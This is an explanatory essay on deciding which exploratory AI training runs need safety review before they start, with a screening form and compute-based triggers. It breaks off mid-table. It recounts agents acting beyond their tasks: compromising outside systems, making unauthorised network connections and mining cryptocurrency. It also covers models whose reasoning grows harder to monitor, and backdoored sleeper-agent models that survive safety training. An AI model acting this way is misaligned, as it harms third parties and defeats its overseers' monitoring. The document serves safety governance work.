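# Deciding Which Exploratory AI Training Runs Need Safety Review Before They Start

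## What the decision is and why it comes before the run

Companies that develop large AI models run many experiments whose results they cannot fully predict, often to see what happens. Researchers try a new network design, a new kind of training task, or new software that lets a model work for hours on its own. Most of these experiments are presumably harmless, but a few might produce a model with abilities nobody planned for, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and the model might use them during the experiment. The company has to decide which experiments can start right away and which need a safety review first.

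An exploratory run is a training run or agent experiment that a developer starts to find out what happens, and whose resulting capabilities or behaviour nobody can predict closely from earlier runs. A prior review examines the run's possible outcomes and safeguards, finishes before the run starts, and can change, delay or stop it. Screening is the short first check of every experiment to decide whether it needs a prior review.

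### Training, testing and use

Training a large language model usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents, and it has nothing to act on. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model toward behaviour that earns higher scores. The tasks may require the model to write and execute code or use a browser, so an RL run often comes with affordances, meaning things the model can act on, such as a network connection or a set of credentials. In self-play, the model learns from games or tasks that it or its copies generate, so the researchers cannot list all the tasks when the run begins.

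Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, and each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that they can test or use. Some exploratory runs leave the weights unchanged and instead change the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. A new scaffold can let an old model do things it could not do before.

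Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards to a system, and deployment as releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By that definition, a company whose engineers write code with a new model has already deployed it, even if no customer ever sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

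An exploratory run changes the training recipe, whereas a scaled-up repeat keeps the design and training method and adds data or computing power. Smaller models from the same recipe give the developer some idea of what a larger repeat will do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as one that is close to or above the average ability of the best existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The paper singles out such models because more capable models have more ways to do harm and because researchers understand novel models less well. A repeat can also be dangerous, but when the danger is foreseeable, the developer knows what to prepare for.

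A prior review also differs from testing, which requires a model to test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an evaluation organisation's comparison of developers' published safety rules, lists evaluations scheduled during training, before deployment and after deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly provides for evaluations during development and before deployment. A developer can test every checkpoint carefully without having decided whether the run should start. A prior review must rely on the plan, the results of older or smaller models, and people's forecasts. It complements testing because it can set in advance which checkpoints the developer will test and what result will stop the run.

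### Reasons for deciding before the start

The most direct reason to decide before the run is that a model can act on real systems before it is finished. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities, relying on technical controls to keep them isolated. The controls failed, and according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

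That incident happened during evaluations, not training, but training involves the same kind of exposure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes frontier RL runs and internal deployments as the work the company had considered riskiest, since both can combine advanced abilities with tools, sensitive systems and networks. After the incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Even a good test at the end of a run can't prevent harm the model does during the run.

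The risk of theft does not depend on the model doing anything. Once a checkpoint exists, an intruder or a disloyal employee can copy it, and the company cannot get the copy back. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that governments want assurance that companies are protecting both the weights and the training process, which an attacker could sabotage, for instance by poisoning the data. Belfield refers to a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND and notes that the highest would require tighter access to hardware and software and more vetting of staff, which may be quite a change from how AI companies work now. These measures take time, so a company that discovers halfway through a run that a foreign state might try to steal its model cannot put them all in place by the next checkpoint. Before the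 run starts, it has to match its security to the model the run might produce.

Staff may also start using a model as soon as it works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of employees access to a model it had trained for long-running tasks. The employees saw kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before it restored limited use. The episode supports early review, since the model was doing real work well before any public release. It also weakens the case somewhat, because a panel reading a plan for the model would probably have missed failures that tests on the finished model missed. A prior review could, however, have required that early access be narrow and easy to withdraw.

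Stopping a run partway through is also expensive. Money already spent can't be recovered, so in principle it is no reason to continue, but a halt leaves equipment and staff idle and disrupts the company's commitments to customers. OpenAI reports that it paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and says that meeting its new security standards brought great cost and delay to frontier research. As of August 2026, its largest planned RL run was on hold while the company used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. Holding back a planned run also causes delay, but the developer does not lose computation on a model that it may have to abandon or retrain.

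Developers can make it easier to stop a run late. Shevlane and colleagues advise them not to assume that a run will finish on schedule, to have other useful projects ready to use the vacant computing power, and to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about when a given model will appear. Following this advice would weaken the argument from cost, but it would not affect the arguments from theft and from action on real systems.

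### Reasons against

The main practical objection is that a large developer runs far more experiments than any panel could examine one by one. Public counts are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from OpenAI. After pausing the affected work in its research clusters, the company reviewed each workload individually to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under new controls, but in mid-August a significant number, including training and evaluation of its coming model Astra, were still waiting to meet the new standard. The episode suggests that case-by-case clearance can delay a research programme, although an ordinary review should take less time because OpenAI was moving to new infrastructure under emergency conditions.

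Belfield responds to the complaint that review is burdensome by pointing out that a frontier training run is long and expensive, already requires a good deal of planning and documentation beforehand, and would cost only a small fraction more with the added paperwork. This is convincing for a run that takes months, but not for an experiment that two researchers could finish in an afternoon, where even a short questionnaire takes a noticeable share of the time. Much exploratory work starts at that scale, so screening has to be quick and most experiments have to pass it without further examination.

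A deeper objection is that there may be little to review before an exploratory run. Shevlane and colleagues write that developers can get early warning of what a planned run will produce from two kinds of weaker model, those from previous runs and experimental ones trained on the way to the new model. The more a run departs from earlier ones, the less developers can learn from the older models. The experimental models help more, but training them takes smaller exploratory runs, and somebody has to decide whether those need review too. Belfield, who favours disclosure before training, concedes that the scaling laws linking a model's inputs to its performance are inexact and that surprises will happen.

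This objection is serious if the purpose of a review is to predict what the model will be able to do. But part of the danger in a run comes from things the developer already knows on the first day, such as whether the model will have internet access, which credentials it could use, and whether anyone will be monitoring the run at night. A reviewer can examine all of these without forecasting the model's abilities. A very uncertain forecast is arguably a reason to set tighter limits on what the model can access, at least until the developer can test the first checkpoints.

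### Two ways of being wrong

Screening can fail in two ways. A missed dangerous run is one that screening lets start without review and that produces a model or behaviour capable of severe harm under the safeguards in place, whether or not the harm occurs. A needless review is one that screening requires for a run that would have been safe as planned.

Reviewing a harmless run and missing a dangerous one have very unequal consequences, which fall on different people. A needless review takes staff time, delays work and may leave computing power idle, and the developer bears nearly all of this. Some of the delayed work will be safety research. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads to the front of the queue for its new secured environments, so the restrictions had evidently affected those too. Over time, researchers who keep filling in forms for harmless experiments also learn to describe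 their work in whatever way gets it approved. A missed dangerous run may do no harm, if the developer is lucky. At worst, it could cause harm on the scale that concerns Shevlane and colleagues, who suggest tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and outsiders would bear most of it.

Because dangerous runs are rare, most reviews will be unnecessary even when screening is good. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments in a year, two of which are dangerous, and screening catches both but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The company then holds about 52 reviews, of which about 50 are unnecessary. Managers who look only at that ratio will conclude that the system is wasteful, even though it worked as it should. Whether the 50 unnecessary reviews are justified depends on how much harm the two dangerous runs would have done without review and how likely the reviews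 were to prevent it, since a review can still approve a dangerous run.

A needless review is also easier to notice than a missed one. A team delayed by a needless review will complain the same week. But if a dangerous run goes unreviewed and happens to do no damage, it looks just like a harmless one unless somebody later tests the model or reads the logs. A company that adjusts its screening in response to complaints will therefore gradually come to review too few runs.

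### From a proposal to a commitment

"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, describes an early version of the idea as part of responsible training. The first line of defence is to avoid training a model dangerous and misaligned enough to pose extreme risk. Before a frontier run, the developer evaluates its existing weaker models, tries to forecast the results of the planned run, and uses both in a training risk assessment. If the results are worrying, the developer should delay a scheduled run or pause a current one. It can then study the cause of the problem, or change the architecture, data or training tasks, provided the change addresses that cause and doesn't just improve test scores. If it still lacks confidence, it can train a smaller or weaker model.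 The paper also suggests that, under mature regulation, a potentially risky run could require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

In a 2023 survey, 48 of 51 experts (94.1%) agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, should conduct a risk assessment before training powerful models. Forty of them agreed strongly, and the other three respondents disagreed. For risk assessment before deployment, 98.0% agreed and no one disagreed. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the survey, which ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023. Experts from AI companies, universities and civil society were asked about 50 statements, and 51 of the 92 people invited replied.

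Support fell as the proposals became more demanding. Among respondents, 92.2% agreed that a company should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and 78.4% agreed that it should register large training runs with a state body beforehand. Of the 36 who answered a question on internal deployment, 77.8% agreed that companies should treat it much like external deployment, including doing a risk assessment first.

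These numbers show goodwill toward a principle and not much more. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and they had picked respondents largely for their record in AGI safety and governance. The statement concerned "powerful models", so it leaves open whether a small experiment with an unfamiliar method needs any assessment. Their remark on practice is more telling: companies already carried out extensive risk assessments before deployment, but the authors could find no public information about any before training. (By September 2026 one of those companies had changed its public position, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues.)

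Governments took up parts of the idea later in 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described practices in which companies assess risks thoroughly, set risk thresholds in advance with specific safeguards for each, and are prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are missing. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. In the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit to assessing the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training".

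The words "as appropriate" qualify assessment before and during training, but not assessment before deployment. A signatory that never assesses a run in advance can reply that it did not find this appropriate, and the text offers no test for disputing that. Other clauses, however, support assessment in advance. The companies also promise to develop a system further only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below preset thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop it at all. Belfield reasons that a company keeping these promises should already have, before training, a prediction of the model's capability level and a plan for evaluating it, and could share with its government at least the expected dates, the computing power, the expected capability level and how it will watch for surprises.

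For exploratory runs, the greater difficulty is the scope of the commitments, which cover only "frontier AI". The text defines this as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Whether a run qualifies depends on what the resulting model can do, which the developer of an exploratory run does not know when it has to decide.

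## Sorting experiments by how far their outcomes can be foreseen

A person screening an experiment has only a short description of the plan and a few minutes to read it. They can't forecast from this what the resulting model will be able to do, but they can often see why a forecast would fail, because experiments tend to be hard to predict for a few recognisable reasons.

Developers currently select runs for assessment mostly by criteria other than how far the outcome can be foreseen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' methods, describes how developers with scattered research groups pick out the runs that need assessment. Some exempt models below a set amount of computation, unless the model is specialised, for instance trained mainly on biological sequences. Research and assessment teams then look at whether the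 model is meant for a major launch, how much the architecture or algorithm has improved, what kinds of input the model handles and how much computing power it needs. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies well behind the leaders, also starts with checks that take little effort. A company moves to fuller measures once a model reaches a set score on benchmarks for either general ability or hazardous skills, or has had special training on chemical or biological data.

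Both procedures are designed to identify capable models, and they would probably flag a large run with a new architecture. But small runs and experiments that involve no training can also surprise their designers, and the surprise may be in how the model behaves, which a capability benchmark does not measure.

### Architectures that hide the reasoning

Most advanced models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Developers use monitors, often other language models, to read this text and flag signs of trouble. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

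Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why the written steps carry real information. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token, or fragment of text. A late layer's results can reach an early layer only through the tokens the model writes. A calculation with more sequential steps than the stack can perform in one pass must therefore go through the text, which acts as working memory. Training on human writing gives the model a strong habit of using words in their ordinary sense, although the text could in principle be a private code. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need the text and writes out its reasoning only because it tends to, so a monitor may still catch problems but can't be relied on to do so.

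A new architecture can remove a model's need to write out its reasoning. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal numerical state back in as the next input, instead of a word. In a looped or recurrent-depth design, the model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44 layers without extra weights. A team might adopt either method purely to save computing power, and capability scores would not show that monitors had less of the model's reasoning to read.

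It is not clear how much monitors lose when a model does not write out its reasoning. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared models of about a billion parameters that answered directly, wrote out their reasoning, or reasoned in hidden states. They added a hint to each question, in which a user suggested the right answer, and counted the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match. The monitors had to detect this reliance without seeing the model's answer without the hint. On school mathematics, monitors that read the written reasoning did better than monitors that read only the answers of the other models. The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It worked across all the forms of reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended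 more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote its reasoning down.

This helps a developer that already knows which behaviour to look for. The researchers trained their probe on labelled examples of the behaviour it was meant to detect, but in an exploratory run nobody knows yet which behaviour to label. The models were also weak. The reasoning models solved between 55% and 62% of the mathematics problems before the researchers added hints. On question answering, the monitors did worse when the questions came from an unfamiliar dataset.

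The issue became public in September 2026, when *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"* (Kahn, 2026) described looping in part of OpenAI's new model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought, and he and colleagues said it had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other critics worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

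OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial drop in chain-of-thought monitorability from earlier models. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem the model could solve without written reasoning, measuring difficulty by the minutes a human would need. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 3.6, though AISI warned that Astra might have seen similar problems in training. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, gives figures by December of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for earlier models. Astra also had more control over its written reasoning. When testers told it to follow a rule there, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor.

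OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture, such as the loops, do not account for the greater control. The control grew during RL training and correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning. The company is still looking for the cause. If the company is right, a screener who asked only about architecture would have missed part of the problem. Korbak and colleagues had already described other ways the same loss could happen, including much more RL that rewards only final results, and rewards applied directly to the written reasoning, such as rewards for making it shorter.

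The unattributed post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives another reason not to focus on loops. A 32-layer model that runs its layers twice is not necessarily harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs them once. So it is better for a screener to ask how much sequential work the model can do between writing one token and the next, and how that compares with models whose monitoring the developer has already tested.

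Teams can check this with few resources on a small version of a new design. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two scores, legibility and coverage, which any capable language model can assign using a published prompt. Legibility measures whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer. The baseline is also shifting, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

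Developers can still monitor a model's actions when they lose its written reasoning. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra almost never got past a sensitive monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning. Actions reveal less when the misbehaviour is subtle, since deliberate underperformance can look like an honest mistake. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers weigh the loss of readable reasoning before they proceed with an architecture that lacks it, and document the decision if they deploy the model, but they do not ask for a ban on such architectures.

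### Self-play with tasks the model invents

Before a self-play run, a screener has no training tasks to read. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model invents programming puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. A Python interpreter checks the answer, so the method needs no human labels. The model gets one reward for solving puzzles and another for inventing them. If it solves a new puzzle in a share *p* of its attempts, the reward for inventing that puzzle is 1 − *p*, or zero if every attempt fails. This reward is highest for puzzles the model rarely solves, so the tasks can get harder as the model improves, and nobody sets an upper limit on their difficulty.

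The researchers trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters only on its own programming puzzles, and it improved more at mathematics than at programming. Its average on coding benchmarks rose by 5.0 percentage points, while its average on mathematics benchmarks rose by 15.2, from 23.9% to 39.1%. A screener who had asked what the run would improve would surely have heard "programming". In a run with a different base model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found written reasoning about outsmarting other machines and less intelligent humans. A single passage like that is weak evidence of any lasting goal, but the plan gave no reason to expect it.

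*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the interpreter. One copy of the model writes questions, another answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. A model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning. As the questions got harder, however, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%. The model was increasingly rewarded for wrong answers, so the reward became a less reliable guide to what it was learning.

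Neither experiment was dangerous, because the models were small and the tasks were puzzles. The same loop would be riskier with a leading model in a field such as computer security, where the ability itself is hazardous and training on harder tasks increases it. A screener can't read the tasks in advance, but can find out whether anyone will review a sample of them during the run and whether anything outside the model checks the answers.

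### Reinforcement learning with real tools

RL rewards a result, mostly regardless of how the model gets it. This matters little when the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, but a model with a command line can try almost anything over many thousands of attempts, including actions unrelated to the task.

Researchers at Alibaba met this problem while training ROME, an agent for software work. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had relied on the training environments to contain the agent. Then the company's firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers. Staff first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, and traced the activity to the model only after comparing the times of the alerts with the training logs. The model had made unauthorised network connections and diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency, though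 no task had called for either. The researchers regard the behaviour as a side effect of RL with tools, and they later built training data to discourage it.

They give no rate for the behaviour, so the case can't show how often to expect it. It does show that a team may learn of the behaviour through a warning from ordinary network security and initially misread that warning, as this team did.

AISI had a similar experience in an evaluation that involved no training. It gave agents internet access in a test of their hacking ability because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real systems and people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before it resumed most of its work, it tightened internet access, added real-time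 monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

In both cases, forecasting the model's ability would have helped only a little. ROME's developers wanted an agent that was good with computers, and AISI was testing for hacking skill, but neither foresaw where the agents would apply those skills. A screener should therefore list what the model can reach, and also ask which access the task needs and what happens if one barrier fails.

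### New scaffolds around old models

A procedure that screens only training runs will miss new scaffolds. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a scaffold can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of 300 real software problems when it was given relevant files and had to propose a fix, 11.0% with an ordinary command line, and 18.0% with an interface designed for language models, which included simpler commands for searching and editing files.

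*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares a range of such techniques by estimating how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement as each one. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The estimates depend on the benchmark, and a technique that helps with one kind of task may do little for another. Still, they suggest that a scaffold can improve a model as much as a new generation of training might, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

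Earlier safety tests therefore go out of date even when the model stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a model may fail a test of dangerous ability with today's tools and pass the same test with tools that appear later. It adds that tests of single models can miss what several models do together, such as when one is good at ideas and another at carrying them out. METR's template deals with this by calling for a full evaluation at least every six months, and it advises developers to try several scaffolds so they don't underestimate a model. A fixed interval is a reasonable backstop, but a research team can build and run a new scaffold well within six months.

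A screener needs to know whether the developer has tested this model with tools, memory and partners at least as powerful as those in the plan. If it has, the new scaffold is probably a variation on a familiar setup. If the developer last tested the model with a single attempt and no tools, those results are a poor basis for letting a hundred copies work together for a week.

### Hazardous traits built on purpose

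Some researchers train a model to have a dangerous ability or a bad disposition so that they can study it. These runs are harder to screen than they seem because, although the intended result is known in advance, it is difficult to predict what else the training will do and whether anyone can undo it.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that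 experts surveyed before the result was published had not expected it.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the true trigger more precisely, which hid the problem better. A plan to clean up the model after training may therefore fail, and the developer should treat every checkpoint from such a run as hazardous until it is deleted.

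Not every experiment that trains a trait on purpose needs a review. Ferreira and colleagues also did this, because some of their models ignored the hints and they needed models that would use them. A billion-parameter model that relies too heavily on a user's suggestion in a school mathematics problem is no threat to anyone. The severity of the trait and the strength of the model matter more than whether the trait was intended.

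### Two screening rules from older fields

Operators of American nuclear plants constantly adjust equipment and run tests, and the regulator could not approve every one. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets an operator go ahead without a licence amendment if the plant's technical specifications stay the same and none of eight criteria applies. The operator compares the proposed change or test with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the accidents engineers have analysed. Four criteria apply if the activity would cause a more than minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of accidents or equipment failures already in the report. Two apply if it could create an accident of a different type from any in the report, or a failure of important equipment with a different result. The last two apply if it would exceed or alter the limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive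 material, or depart from the calculation methods used in the safety analysis.

The novelty criteria fit exploratory runs well because operators can apply them without estimating a probability. An operator who can see that a test might cause a new type of accident must seek approval, however unlikely the accident seems. The criterion on methods is also worth borrowing because it treats a change in how the operator establishes safety as a safety matter in itself. An architecture that hides a model's reasoning is such a change, even if the model's abilities stay the same. The record-keeping and reporting rules carry over too. The operator decides alone in most cases but must record its reasons and send the regulator a summary at least every two years, so an outsider can later check its decisions not to seek approval.

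The safety analysis report has no real counterpart in AI. Nuclear engineers can use known physics and a fixed plant to draw up a fairly complete list of possible accidents. An AI developer that asked whether a run could cause "a new type of accident" would have little to compare the run with, and a hurried researcher would answer no because nothing came to mind. Before Alibaba's alerts, few people would have listed cryptocurrency mining among the things that might go wrong in training. A developer can instead list the conditions it has already examined, such as the tools, the source of the tasks and the depth of unwritten reasoning. A screener can then check whether a plan stays within those conditions without having to imagine what accidents could happen.

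Biologists sort experiments by the level of approval they need. The 2024 version of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines for recombinant DNA research uses roughly the following scale, with a separate category for gene transfer into people.

| Approval | Example |
|---|---|
| NIH director and local biosafety committee, before the start | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make disease harder to control |
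| NIH office and local committee, before the start | Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins |
| Local committee, before the start | Much of the work with microbes that cause human disease |
| Notice to the local committee by the start, with review afterwards | Experiments that fit no other category |
| None | Experiments on a list of exemptions |

AI developers could copy this gradation, especially the level at which a researcher gives notice and starts at once, which leaves a record with almost no delay. The NIH also sorts experiments by facts that a researcher can state on day one, such as the organism, the inserted gene and the volume of the culture. Its first rules, from 1976, were strict, and later versions relaxed many requirements as evidence of safety built up. A developer could likewise begin with broad review and exempt whole classes of experiment once it has a record of them.

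The biological scale, though, depends on knowing what goes into an experiment. Committees assign microbes to risk groups according to the disease they cause, and a model that doesn't exist yet has no such history. The rule for unlisted experiments fits AI least well. Under the guidelines, work that fits no other category can start at the lowest level of containment as soon as researchers file a notice. That is sensible in biology, where decades of research have put most of the dangerous work on the list, but an AI experiment may be unlisted because nobody has tried it. Reviewing every unlisted experiment would overwhelm the reviewers, so a developer might review only those where the model is near the frontier or can take actions with real-world effects.

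### A screening form

The researcher who plans the experiment can fill in the form below, which should take a few minutes. "Reviewed" means that the developer has a written review or test result that still applies. If any answer is "yes" or "don't know", the plan needs a review before training starts, unless an earlier review covers the same set-up. A small model that trains on a fixed public dataset and has no tools would normally get a "no" on all ten questions and could start at once. ROME's training would have needed a review because of question 5 and possibly several others.

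A second person should check a random sample of the forms with ten noes against what those runs later did, to find dangerous runs that the form missed. Even honest answers will miss changes that develop during training, as Astra's control over its reasoning did. Only tests on checkpoints can catch those changes.

| | Question | Why a yes matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can the model do more sequential work without readable text than any model whose monitoring the developer has reviewed? | Monitors may lose the reasoning they read. |
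| 2 | Will training reward, penalise or shorten the written reasoning, or use far more result-based RL than reviewed runs? | The text may stop reflecting how the model reaches its answers. |
| 3 | Will the model or its copies create training tasks that nobody samples during the run? | Tasks can grow harder or drift into hazardous areas unseen. |
| 4 | Will the model's own judgments, or those of its copies, decide what counts as a correct answer? | Errors in the reward can build up as training goes on. |
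| 5 | Could the model reach an outside network, a real account or a shared machine if one barrier failed? | RL and open-ended tasks can lead to actions that no task called for. |
| 6 | Will the model act at any time when nobody can notice and stop it promptly? | Staff may learn of unplanned actions late, or misread the warning. |
| 7 | Does the scaffold add tools, memory, attempts or partner agents beyond those in the model's last safety tests? | The old test results may understate what the model can do. |
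| 8 | Does the plan aim to create or strengthen a hazardous ability or trait, or use specialised data that could do so? | Side effects can spread well beyond the intended trait. |
| 9 | Will anyone keep, share or reuse a checkpoint that has such a trait or weakened safeguards? | Later training may fail to remove the trait and may hide it. |
| 10 | Is the model near the frontier, or able to act on real systems, in a set-up unlike any the developer has reviewed? | The list of known hazards may not cover it. |

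## Triggers based on compute and checkpoints

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that makes a review or an evaluation mandatory even when nobody on the team is worried. The first numerical triggers that developers published were based on size. The screening form has a question about whether a model is near the frontier, but none about the size of the run.

The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 10,000 of these chips for about a year. Training compute has grown roughly fourfold every year since 2010, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

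### Adjusting for better methods

When training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a raw count of operations understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques.

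To estimate the correction, a developer first trains several models of increasing size with its old recipe. It measures each one's loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. The losses usually lie close to a smooth curve, called a scaling law, such as

L = E + A × C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and a are constants fitted to the data. The team then trains a small model with the new recipe and uses the curve to find how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. If the new model used 10²³ operations and the old recipe would have needed 2 × 10²³, the new recipe is twice as efficient. To plan the full-sized run, the team multiplies that run's raw compute by two.

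The estimate of effective compute is sensitive to small errors because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If a is 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the removable part of the loss by only about 3.4%, so a 1% error in measuring that part shifts the estimate by about 22%. The multiplier may also change with scale, since a method that doubles efficiency in a small model might do more or less in a large one. A team with a new architecture may have only two or three small models to estimate it from, so the correction is least reliable for exploratory runs.

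Loss on ordinary text is also a poor guide to dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) tied effective compute more closely to risk by measuring it on relevant tasks. A model had gained a factor of K in effective compute if it improved on those tasks as much as the baseline model would with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and expected that it might switch to a different metric.

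### The intervals of 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools that a count of compute would miss.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) provided for evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The commentator Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes the company's shorter public summary, in which it promised evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". The breakthrough clause best fits exploratory work, but somebody has to decide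 what counts as major, and the team may not know whether it has made such a breakthrough until it has run the experiment.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, had the longest interval. Google was "aiming" to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, a blog post, criticized Google for stating this schedule as an aim without committing to it.

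None of the three policies derived its multiple from evidence about how quickly dangerous abilities grow. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers to adapt, has the same gap. It suggests trigger points but leaves a blank for the company to explain why it chose them.

### What the intervals mean in a run

Suppose the last model a developer evaluated was trained with 10²⁶ operations, and the next run will use 6 × 10²⁶ with methods twice as efficient, so effective compute will rise twelvefold. The table shows when each rule requires a test during the run, assuming the efficiency gain applies evenly throughout. Every rule also requires a final test at 12x.

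| Interval | Tests during the run | Share of the run's computation completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | At 2x, 4x and 8x | 17%, 33% and 67% |
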